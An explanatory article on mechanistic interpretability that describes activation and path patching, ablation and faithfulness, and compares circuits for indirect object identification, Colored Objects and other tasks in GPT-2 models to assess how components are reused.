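# Reuse of circuit components across tasks, and their preservation through fine-tuning, in language models

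## Circuits, patching, and the questions of reuse and preservation

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a neural network that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. It is usually a small fraction of the whole network. Circuits are a main object of study in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by working out its internal computations. Researchers typically take one language model and one narrow task, search for the components that matter to the task, and describe what each contributes. Any such result raises the questions of reuse, whether different tasks depend on the same components, and preservation, whether a circuit still produces its behaviour after fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data.

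If circuits for different tasks share components, analyzing one circuit helps explain others. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the pessimistic case, in which a model handles each task differently and a complete list of its circuits would be no more helpful to a reader than the full model. Preservation determines how long an analysis stays valid. Developers usually keep training after the base model, and if a circuit disappears in the first round of fine-tuning, we learn little from it about the model people end up using.

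### Inside a transformer

Language models such as GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) are transformers. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. The model keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers at each token's position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

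A layer consists of a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention heads move information from one position to another. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives more attention to positions whose keys match better. It then adds up the values at those positions, weighted by attention, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. The MLP block is a bank of neurons that transforms the vector at each position independently of the others.

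After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

Head 12.3 is head 3 in layer 12, with both counts starting at zero. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, numbered 0.0 to 11.11. Below, "component" means an attention head or an MLP block unless neurons or features are named. The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream, so an experimenter can replace one head's output without changing the outputs of the other heads in that layer. All the methods below rely on this.

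### Patching

Patching replaces an activation (the output of some component) in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Merullo and colleagues explain it with two sentences that both begin "Then, Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school." Sentence A continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the correct next word is "Matthew". Sentence B continues "Matthew gave a ring to", and the correct next word is "Robert". To test a head, researchers run the model on A and store the head's output. They then run the model on B, replacing the head's output with the stored one. If the logits move from "Robert" towards "Matthew", the head carries information relevant to the choice. Repeating this for every head shows which ones matter.

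The direction of the swap affects which components the map includes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish restoring a behaviour in a run that lacks it from breaking it in a run that has it. Restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour, breaking tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. If the behaviour needs two components at once, restoring either one alone does nothing, but breaking either one damages the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still produces it.

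The choice of sentences matters just as much, because patching traces only the differences between them. In both A and B one name occurs twice, so a component that detects that a name is repeated, but not which one, can look irrelevant. Replacing the second "Robert" with a third name reveals that component. Anyone comparing the circuits of two tasks should therefore first check the altered sentences each study used.

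Plain activation patching has a further limit. A change to one head alters the input of every later component, so a head may matter only because another head reads what it wrote. Path patching isolates the effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver. It takes four forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model from input to logits):

1. Run the model on A and store all activations.
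2. Run it on B and store all activations.
3. Run it on B again with the sender's output from A. Hold the later heads at their stored B values, but let the receiver recompute, and store the result.
4. Run it on B once more, with the sender left as it was, and insert the receiver's stored result. The change in the logits measures how much the path from sender to receiver matters.

The receiver can be the logits, or only the queries, keys or values of a later head. Merullo and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute throughout, so a "direct" path in their results may pass through MLP blocks but never through another head.

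All this is slow. Testing components one at a time needs a new run for each, and GPT-2 Small alone has 32,491 connections between components, by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients. For an activation *a* and its replacement *a′*, the estimated change in the score *L* is

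(*a′* − *a*) · ∂*L*/∂*a*

The estimate multiplies how far the activation would move by how steeply the score responds to small movements. It assumes that this response is linear, which it often isn't. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the estimates with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, and the scores correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27). The method still recovered published circuits about as well as slower methods did. Hanna and colleagues reduce the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs, five in their experiments. Many of the larger comparisons of circuits use this variant, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients).

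### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution altogether. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred mean ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the usual average as a baseline. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results in practice.

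Ablation also gives the standard test of a proposed circuit. Ablate everything outside the circuit, let the rest run, and see how much of the behaviour remains. If *F* is the average score on the task, *C* the circuit and *M* the whole model, then

faithfulness = *F*(*C*) / *F*(*M*)

A common choice of *F* is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Hanna and colleagues subtract the model's score on altered inputs from both the numerator and the denominator, so that a circuit contributing nothing scores 0 and one that matches the model scores 1.

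Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a faithfulness score reflects the ablation method as well as the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. The studies differed in whether they ablated components or connections, what they replaced them with, and at which token positions. A score reported without its ablation method is close to meaningless, and scores from different methods are not comparable.

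### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the Matthew and Robert sentences. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The table gives the roles of the circuit's 26 heads on sentence A, where "Robert" occurs twice and the answer is "Matthew".

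| Kind of head | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "Robert" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "Robert" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "Robert" to the token after the first |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the repetition on to the last position and steer the mover heads away from "Robert" |
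| Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Matthew" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the mover heads are ablated |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to the logits to find the three mover heads, which put an average attention of 0.59 on the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

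Wang and colleagues then found the inhibition heads by path patching to the mover heads' queries. These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "Robert" and pass on which name is repeated and where it first appeared. To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with different names or a different order of names. The position signal, which originates in the duplicate-token and induction heads, had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

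Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads in small models as heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has occurred and "A" comes again, they attend to "B" and make it more likely as the next token. In the IOI circuit, the same attention pattern marks where the repeated name first appeared. So when a familiar head turns up in a second circuit, its usual function is an unreliable guide to what it does there.

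When all other heads are mean-ablated, the circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference. However, that test leaves the MLP blocks intact, and the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first are ablated, so the 26 heads are not sufficient on their own. Ablating all three mover heads lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensate. Ablating a component can therefore have little effect even if the model relies mostly on that component when nothing is ablated.

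Wang and colleagues tried to catch such gaps with a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked that the two scores stayed close. The scores stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the scores differed by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

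The published circuit explains GPT-2 Small's correct answers much better than its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the 884 sentences in a pool of 100,000 on which the model picks the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the circuit's normalised faithfulness was 0.956 (0.644 when activations from another sentence replaced the means), yet it reproduced only 15.2% of these errors and gave the right name in the rest. On a separate test set, adding further heads at chosen positions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while barely worsening the circuit's results on sentences the model gets right. In most of the recovered cases, the added heads changed the signal from the inhibition heads, and the existing mover heads then copied the wrong name.

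### Behaviour, mechanism and realisation

"The same circuit" can mean at least three things. Two models may show the same behaviour, such as producing the right name when given the same sentences. They may share a mechanism, the steps that compute the answer, regardless of which components carry them out. For IOI, the steps are to detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it, and copy the remaining name. Or they may share a realisation, the particular components that carry out the mechanism in a given model.

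Merullo and colleagues found largely the same IOI mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model of the same family, but with different heads performing the steps. Heads 12.3 and 13.4, for instance, act as inhibition heads there. The mechanism differs in that the negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium lowers the logit of the repeated name, which helps, whereas those in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the correct name. Whether this counts as the same mechanism depends on how finely one describes the steps. Even within GPT-2 Small, duplicate-token and induction heads detect the same repetition in different ways.

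Two tasks can also share components without sharing a mechanism, and this case is the most likely to mislead. A head or MLP block that appears in two circuits may perform different functions in each, or nearly every task may need it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, warn that overlap alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities from a common algorithm. Reuse in the strict sense means that the same component contributes causally to both tasks. Merullo and colleagues claimed this for IOI and a task of naming an object's colour. They also argued that the two tasks share most of their mechanism, which requires separate evidence.

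Studying preservation means comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights but not the architecture, so head 12.3 in the original model corresponds to head 12.3 in the fine-tuned one, though its function may have changed. A behaviour can survive even if different heads now produce it, and it can improve while the original heads keep their functions. High accuracy after fine-tuning is compatible with either case, so to support a claim of preservation, researchers must run the original circuit's components in the fine-tuned model with everything else ablated.

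## Comparing two tasks head by head: indirect object identification and Colored Objects

When Merullo and colleagues compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, researchers already knew that many tasks use simple components such as induction heads, but not whether a larger part of a circuit, with several heads working together, could serve a second task. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, reports an early result on a small model, but its procedure is still a good one to follow. Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits in the same way, compared the heads, and then used what they knew of one circuit to predict how an intervention would change the other.

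### The two tasks

The first task is IOI, in the Matthew and Robert form. The second, Colored Objects, is a simplified version of a task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt has a worked example followed by a test question. In the paper's illustration, the worked example describes an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup on a table, followed by a question about the textbook's colour and the answer "Orange". The test question lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by "What color is the pencil?" and "A:". The correct next word is "Blue".

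Merullo and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for each task. For Colored Objects, they drew on 17 household objects and eight colours, and gave every prompt the same number of tokens. The altered prompts for patching differ only in which of the three objects the question asks about, and the altered IOI sentences make the other name correct. In both tasks, patching can therefore trace how the model picks one option over the others, but not what makes it produce a name or a colour at all.

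The tasks differ linguistically, but a similar procedure would solve both. In each, the prompt contains the answer along with other candidates, and a repeated word determines which candidate is correct. The repeated word in IOI ("Robert") is itself the wrong answer, while the one in Colored Objects ("pencil") appears next to the right answer.

The study uses GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, because GPT-2 Small did too poorly on Colored Objects to be worth analysing. GPT-2 Medium prefers the right name in every IOI sentence but gives the right colour in only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts. It always answers with one of the three colours in the test question, so random guessing among them would score 33%. The Colored Objects circuit therefore comes from a model that often fails at the task, and the researchers later used those failures in their analysis.

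### Tracing both circuits back from the answer

The search follows the order that Wang and colleagues used in GPT-2 Small:

1. Path-patch each head to the logits at the last position. This finds the heads that write the answer.
2. Path-patch each head to the queries of the heads found in step 1. This finds the heads that steer their attention.
3. Path-patch each head to the values of the heads found in step 2. This finds the heads that supply the information those heads pass on.

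After each step, the researchers looked at where the new heads attend and what they write.

In Colored Objects, step 1 identified mover heads. Head 15.14 is the most important, accounting for 28% of the logit difference. Head 16.15 accounts for 13%, and 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 also contribute. These heads attend from the final colon to the colours in the test question, and the more attention a colour gets, the more strongly they write it. Most of them also copy the name in IOI, where 18.5 matters much more.

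Step 2 led to different heads in the two tasks. In IOI, they were three inhibition heads: 12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper lists as 13.13 in most places and 13.14 in one appendix. In Colored Objects, they were 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, with a smaller contribution from 13.3. Merullo and colleagues call these content gatherer heads because they attend from the last position to the question, mostly to the second mention of the object and to the word "color".

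The term "content gatherer" comes from Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), who studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* Content gatherer heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the last position. Other heads use that information in their queries to attend to the matching letter, A to D, and copy the letter into the prediction. The most prominent content gatherer, head 24.18, has a much larger total effect than direct effect on the logits, because it works mainly through the heads it steers. This is a good reason to trace a circuit backwards in stages instead of ranking all heads by their direct effect. The content gatherers in GPT-2 Medium attend to the question instead of an answer option, but they share the name because they also gather information at the last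 position and steer the heads that write the answer.

The two circuits overlap heavily again at step 3. In Colored Objects, duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3 attend from the second "pencil" to the first one or to the token after it, and many of the same heads detect the repeated name in IOI. The researchers confirmed the head types by running the model on random sequences of repeated tokens, on which duplicate-token and induction heads show their typical attention patterns.

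Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "blue" contains nothing about the pencil, which comes after it. The mover heads therefore can't find the right colour by matching "pencil" in its vector. Their queries must contain information about the pencil's position, such as its place in the list.

| Step of the mechanism | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads, among them 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 | Largely the same heads |
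| Steer the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 turn them away from the repeated name | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 turn them towards the right colour |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads, among them 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 | Largely the same heads |
| Lower the wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | No head with a significant effect |

To measure the overlap, Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search. At this threshold, the two circuits together contain 32 heads and share 25 of them (78%). Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head are only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherer heads are only in the Colored Objects circuit.

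The researchers chose 2% because it was the strictest cut-off that still included the heads they considered part of either circuit, so the 78% depends on their judgement of which heads belong. They say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. The figure also looks less impressive now than in 2023, because Li and Subramani found that component-level circuits overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks. However, most of that overlap came from MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues did not count in these two circuits.

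### Cutting off the content gatherer heads

If the content gatherer heads carry all the information about which object the question asks about, blocking that information should reduce the model to choosing at random among the three colours. Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending from the last position to the words of the test question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from random choice. When they did the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers, accuracy averaged 49.9% over three draws, the same as with no intervention.

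The appendix reports that either blocking attention to the second mention of the object or zero-ablating the heads was enough to reduce accuracy to about chance. Blocking attention to the word "color" did not reduce accuracy. That doesn't prove the word is irrelevant, because the worked example also indicates that the answer should be a colour.

The comparison with random heads makes this a convincing test of necessity. The model started only 16 points above chance, and the intervention removed nearly all of that margin. When the right colour was first or third in the list, the intervention also made the mover heads attend less to it and more to the wrong colours. This did not happen when the right colour was second, which fits a more general sensitivity of GPT-2 Medium to the order of the objects.

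### The heads that Colored Objects leaves idle

The inhibition heads and the negative mover head would be useful in Colored Objects, because the model has trouble ruling out the two wrong colours. So the researchers looked at what these heads do during the task.

The inhibition heads are active but unhelpful. Head 12.3 attends to the worked example's answer and to the colours in the test question, and it writes against the words it attends to. Inhibiting the worked example's answer makes sense, but the head spreads the rest of its attention over all three test colours without favouring the wrong ones. Replacing the inhibition heads' outputs with those from another prompt raised the logit difference by 1–3%, so their normal outputs work slightly against the right answer. The negative mover head, 19.1, puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which researchers usually take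 as a sign that a head is inactive. The colours and the worked example's answer typically receive less than 5%.

Negative mover heads had puzzled researchers since the original IOI study, in which Wang and colleagues guessed that they might reduce the loss from confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained head 10.7, one of the two in GPT-2 Small, by examining ordinary web text as well as IOI. When earlier layers already predict a word that has occurred in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

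On this account, head 10.7 lowers "Matthew" in IOI because the mover heads have started to predict "Matthew", and it would do the same in any task where other heads copy a word from the text. A circuit diagram for IOI alone would make the head look specific to that task. The account also helps explain why ablating all three mover heads did so little damage. Once the mover heads stop predicting the name, the negative heads stop suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for the ablation to the two negative heads.

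Head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium, which lowers the logit of the wrong name, contributes more to the logit difference in IOI than any other head. Its queries depend on mostly different heads from those that steer the ordinary mover heads. GPT-2 Medium also seems to have heads that suppress the correct name. When McDougall and colleagues searched the model for copy suppression, the two clearest cases were among the three heads that contribute most against the correct name in IOI. The term "negative mover head" therefore means that a head suppresses a word, but doesn't specify which word.

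Whether such heads help or harm can also change as a model trains. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed fixed sets of heads through the training of two models with 160 million parameters. The heads that would become suppressors became strongly helpful late in training. In one model, a set of copying heads harmed performance early in training but later improved it.

### The repair experiment

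Merullo and colleagues then asked what would happen if the idle heads received the right input. They fixed the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 so that each divided its attention from the last position equally between the two wrong colours ("black" and "yellow" in the pencil prompt). The rest of the model ran as usual.

Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no mistakes on prompts it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy reached 81.5% with the inhibition heads alone and 78.1% with the negative mover head alone.

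The result for the negative mover head provides little evidence about whether the two tasks share a circuit. That head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and the model chooses among only three colours, so making the head attend to two of them naturally favours the third. The inhibition heads are more informative, because the direct effect of head 12.3 on the logits is too small to explain the improvement. Most of the gain therefore has to come through later heads. If the model is using the IOI circuit, these should be the mover heads, which would attend less to the inhibited words and so copy the right word more strongly.

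The researchers found this pattern. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Apart from the four altered heads, those whose contributions grew most tended to be the ones that had mattered most as mover heads before the intervention (rank correlation 0.69). For a fair comparison, the researchers measured the changes in attention and contribution on the 496 prompts that GPT-2 Medium had answered correctly from the start. The evidence about the mover heads therefore comes from different prompts than the gain in accuracy, which could only come from prompts the model had got wrong.

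These changes in the mover heads are stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% overlap. The overlap doesn't show what the shared heads do in each task, whereas the repair experiment tested a connection between two groups of heads. The researchers predicted how that connection would affect colours that had not been repeated, knowing only how it works for repeated names. The prediction would have failed if the mover heads responded to inhibition only for names, or only for repeated words, because their attention would not have shifted.

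However, the experimenters supplied the correct attention themselves, which required knowing the answer to each prompt. The experiment shows that the path from inhibition heads to mover heads works in Colored Objects when given the right signal, but not that GPT-2 Medium uses this path in the task. The earlier patching results suggest that it doesn't, or at least that it doesn't benefit from doing so. The evidence for reuse in the strict sense is therefore limited to the mover, duplicate-token and induction heads, since the experiment shows only that the inhibition heads could be reused.

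The rise in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the intervention uses the correct answer to choose where the heads attend. Other heads might produce a similar rise if they were made to attend to the two wrong colours. Anyone repeating the experiment on another pair of tasks should force the same attention on randomly chosen heads in the same layers, as Merullo and colleagues did with random heads in the blocking test, and check whether the mover heads respond the same way.

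Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't direct the inhibition heads correctly on its own because the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so inhibition head 12.3 cannot use anything that content gatherer head 12.15 writes. A deeper model might have suitable inhibition heads in later layers. This is speculation, but it would explain why the same heads work well in IOI, where the repeated name is the word to avoid and the model doesn't have to read a question first.

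Some of the errors were traced to other causes. For instance, mover head 19.15 attends too strongly to the word "brown" and copies it even when the word appears only in the worked example.

### Inhibition heads in a list-recall task

In *Talking Heads*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), the inhibition heads respond to a second task without help. The researchers returned to GPT-2 Small and examined the signal that inhibition heads send to mover head 9.9. They split each head's weight matrices into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream and writes another. In each inhibition head, one or two parts provided most of the connection to 9.9. Deleting the strongest part from a single head usually reduced 9.9's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

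The researchers then replaced a head's output with a vector along the direction that its strongest part writes. With the vector scaled to one extreme, head 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other extreme it avoided the second, regardless of which was correct. The signal therefore marks a position in the sentence rather than a particular name. This agrees with the original IOI study, in which position mattered more than the name, and it helps explain how the same path could work for colours.

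To test the signal outside IOI, the researchers built a "laundry list" task. Each prompt lists 3 to 20 objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. They used 250 prompts for each list length. Without any intervention, the inhibition heads attend strongly to the repeated objects and inhibit them. As in IOI, but not in Colored Objects, the wrong answers are marked by repetition.

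GPT-2 Small still does badly on long lists, so the researchers again tried a repair. They set the outputs of the inhibition heads along three directions according to the correct object's position in the list. Accuracy on three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves on four. Different regions of this three-dimensional space correspond to different list positions, but at around nine or ten objects the regions become small and fragmented, and the intervention helps less. As in Colored Objects, the researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the setting. The improvement shows that the signal can select items from a list, but the evidence that the model uses it this way comes from the heads' behaviour in the unaltered runs. In ordinary web text, too, these heads are active mainly in lists and other places where a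 repetition would be wrong.

### Other tasks and larger models

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects after noticing, while working on it for another project, that solving it seemed to require something like the IOI circuit to select one item from several candidates. Because the choice was not random, the high overlap does not show how much two arbitrary tasks would share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the comparison as evidence that reuse can occur, not as grounds for presuming it in another setting.

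The same paper notes that both of its tasks require a yes or no, so a component they share might process the evidence or merely produce the answer. A similar problem applies to IOI and Colored Objects. Both tasks end with copying a word from the prompt, so they may share mover heads more because their answers take the same form than because the model finds those answers in the same way.

Two further tasks in the paper's appendix show how much the overlap between circuits varies. One is the greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence about a war that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must choose an end year later than 32. The circuit has 18 components, half of them MLP blocks, which do most of the numerical comparison. It shares three induction heads with IOI (17% of its components). It shares the same three with Colored Objects, plus mover head 14.14, which attends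 to the digits of the start year (22% in total).

In the capitals task, the model completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". Early and middle MLP blocks build up information about the country, and seven attention heads use it to raise the capital's logit. Four of the circuit's 16 components (25%) also belong to the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. All four are mover heads, which here attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris", a word that does not occur in the prompt. What these heads write depends on what the MLP blocks have stored at the country's position, so copying is too narrow a description of their function.

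These percentages can't be compared directly with the 78%. For IOI and Colored Objects, the researchers divided the overlap by the number of heads in either circuit and left out MLP blocks. For the other two tasks, they divided by the size of the new circuit alone and included MLP blocks. The capitals circuit shares four of its seven attention heads with the IOI circuit. The tasks do differ, since most of the computation for greater-than and capitals happens in MLP blocks that play almost no part in the other two, but the percentages alone don't measure by how much.

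Larger models complicate the result further. Merullo and colleagues ran only the first step of the search, path patching to the logits, in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, and compared the ten most important heads for each task. The two lists share five heads in GPT-2 Large, all of them mover heads, and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL, four act as mover heads in both tasks and one acts as a negative mover head in both.

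Part of the decline may come from the method. Ten heads are 2.6% of GPT-2 Medium's 384 but only 0.8% of GPT-2 XL's 1,200, so a fixed top ten is a stricter test in larger models, and a head that contributes to both tasks can easily miss one of the lists. The paper's own explanation is that a larger model has more paths for performing the same function, and different tasks needn't use the same one. If so, the two tasks would share a mechanism in GPT-2 XL but rely mainly on different heads.

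That conclusion depends on identifying the heads' functions correctly, which requires more than attention patterns. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for the familiar types of IOI head in three models of roughly a billion parameters and found that heads with a mover head's attention pattern need not be responsible for the model's performance on the task. To establish a common mechanism in GPT-2 XL, researchers would also have to trace the earlier steps of both circuits and show that intervening on the inhibition heads changes the mover heads' attention in both tasks.

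## Measuring overlap and checking it against unrelated tasks

The circuits for IOI and Colored Objects share 78% of their heads, but that number means little unless we know how much two random sets of heads would overlap and how much the circuits of unrelated tasks overlap. The overlap expected between random sets is simple to calculate. Measuring the overlap between unrelated tasks requires tracing more circuits, and researchers who did this often found large overlaps between tasks with nothing obvious in common.

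### Two measures and a chance baseline

The Jaccard index, which many papers call intersection over union, divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap coefficient, or intersection over minimum, divides the same number by the size of the smaller circuit:

*O*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

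The Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient both run from 0 to 1, but they diverge when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 10 heads lies entirely inside one of 40, the overlap coefficient is 1 and the Jaccard index is 0.25. The Jaccard index is therefore the better measure of whether two tasks use the same circuit, while the overlap coefficient is better for checking whether one task's circuit is part of another's.

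Merullo and colleagues found 25 heads shared by the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, four that belong only to the IOI circuit, and three that belong only to the Colored Objects circuit. The circuit sizes implied by this list of differences are 29 and 28 heads, which give a Jaccard index of 25/32, or 0.78, and an overlap coefficient of 25/28, or 0.89.

If both circuits were random draws from the model's *N* heads, the expected number of shared heads would be

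|*A*| × |*B*| / *N* = 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1

The observed overlap is about 12 times that. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the probability of sharing exactly *k* heads:

P(*k*) = C(|*B*|, *k*) × C(*N* − |*B*|, |*A*| − *k*) / C(*N*, |*A*|)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The probability of 25 or more shared heads is below 10⁻³⁰.

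Uniform random draws are an easy baseline to beat, because heads that matter to any task tend to cluster in certain layers. All the GPT-2 Medium heads named in the previous section lie in layers 6 to 19, which contain 224 heads. If random circuits were drawn only from those layers, they would share 3.6 heads on average. This is still far below the observed 25, but the choice of baseline could matter when the observed overlap is closer to chance.

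Chance overlap also grows with circuit size. When each circuit contains a fraction *p* of the model's units, the Jaccard index of two random circuits is about *p*/(2 − *p*). The index is about 0.01 when each circuit contains 2% of the units, 0.05 at 10% and 0.33 at 50%. A reader therefore needs the circuit sizes to interpret a Jaccard index.

### How the cut-off changes the figure

Researchers usually obtain a circuit by ranking components and keeping those above a cut-off, so the measured overlap depends on the cut-off they choose. Suppose a looser cut-off added ten heads to each of the two circuits in GPT-2 Medium. If it added the same ten to both, the Jaccard index would rise from 0.78 to 0.83. If none of the new heads belonged to the other circuit, the index would fall to 0.48.

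In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) studied a larger model, Gemma-9B, and found less overlap among the most important heads than among the weaker ones. They searched for small sets of heads that let the model distinguish correct from incorrect examples of grammar, arithmetic equations and arithmetic word problems. They ran a randomised search 20 times per task and ranked heads by how often it selected them. At a lenient cut-off, the grammar and arithmetic circuits had a Jaccard index of about 20%. At a stricter cut-off, the index fell to about 9%, slightly below the 10% for arithmetic and word problems. At the strictest cut-off, any two tasks shared hardly any heads.

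Some of that decline may be noise. Chowdhary and colleagues found that the selected heads varied from trial to trial, and suspected that several different sets could do the same job. If so, two searches on the same task would also select some different top heads. Repeating the search on one task therefore gives a useful upper limit for the overlap to expect between two tasks.

### Related tasks that share components

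*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) reports a result similar to the one for IOI and Colored Objects. It compares the circuits that GPT-2 Small uses to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. In one prompt, Kyle was born in February, Bob in March and Grant in April, and the model must supply Madison's month. The altered prompts keep the sentence but scramble the sequence. To find each circuit, the researchers started with every component, ablated them one at a time, and discarded each one whose removal left the circuit with more than 80% of the full model's logit difference. They swept back and forth through the layers until they found nothing more to discard.

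Four heads proved important in all three circuits. The table gives the loss in performance when one of them is missing.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 4.4 attends from one member of an ordered sequence to its neighbours, head 7.11 carries information about the sequence to the last position, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member. Lan and colleagues propose that the MLP block in layer 9 then computes the next member. Ablating that block reduces performance by more than 90% in every version. They found a similar set of components in Llama-2-7B.

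These losses are evidence of reuse in the strict sense, but they don't show that the heads are specialised for sequences. Head 0.1, which hurts performance on number words the most when removed, is also a duplicate-token head in the same model's circuit for IOI, a task that doesn't involve continuing a sequence.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) chose tasks whose relations are known exactly. They trained a small transformer of about 58 million parameters on ten string edits, such as copying a string, reversing it, or "echoing" it (copying it and then repeating the last symbol). For each edit, they learned a mask over individual neurons in the outputs of the attention and MLP modules. Training favoured masks that kept few neurons but preserved the model's predictions when every other neuron was fixed at its mean. They also tested the method on models compiled from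 known programs, where it recovered every neuron of the true circuits.

The circuits for echoing a string, repeating it, and swapping its first and last symbols also did well at plain copying. This makes sense because echoing and repeating include copying, and swapping leaves most symbols in place. Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits using set operations such as union, and the resulting subnetworks could handle edits beyond those of the original circuits.

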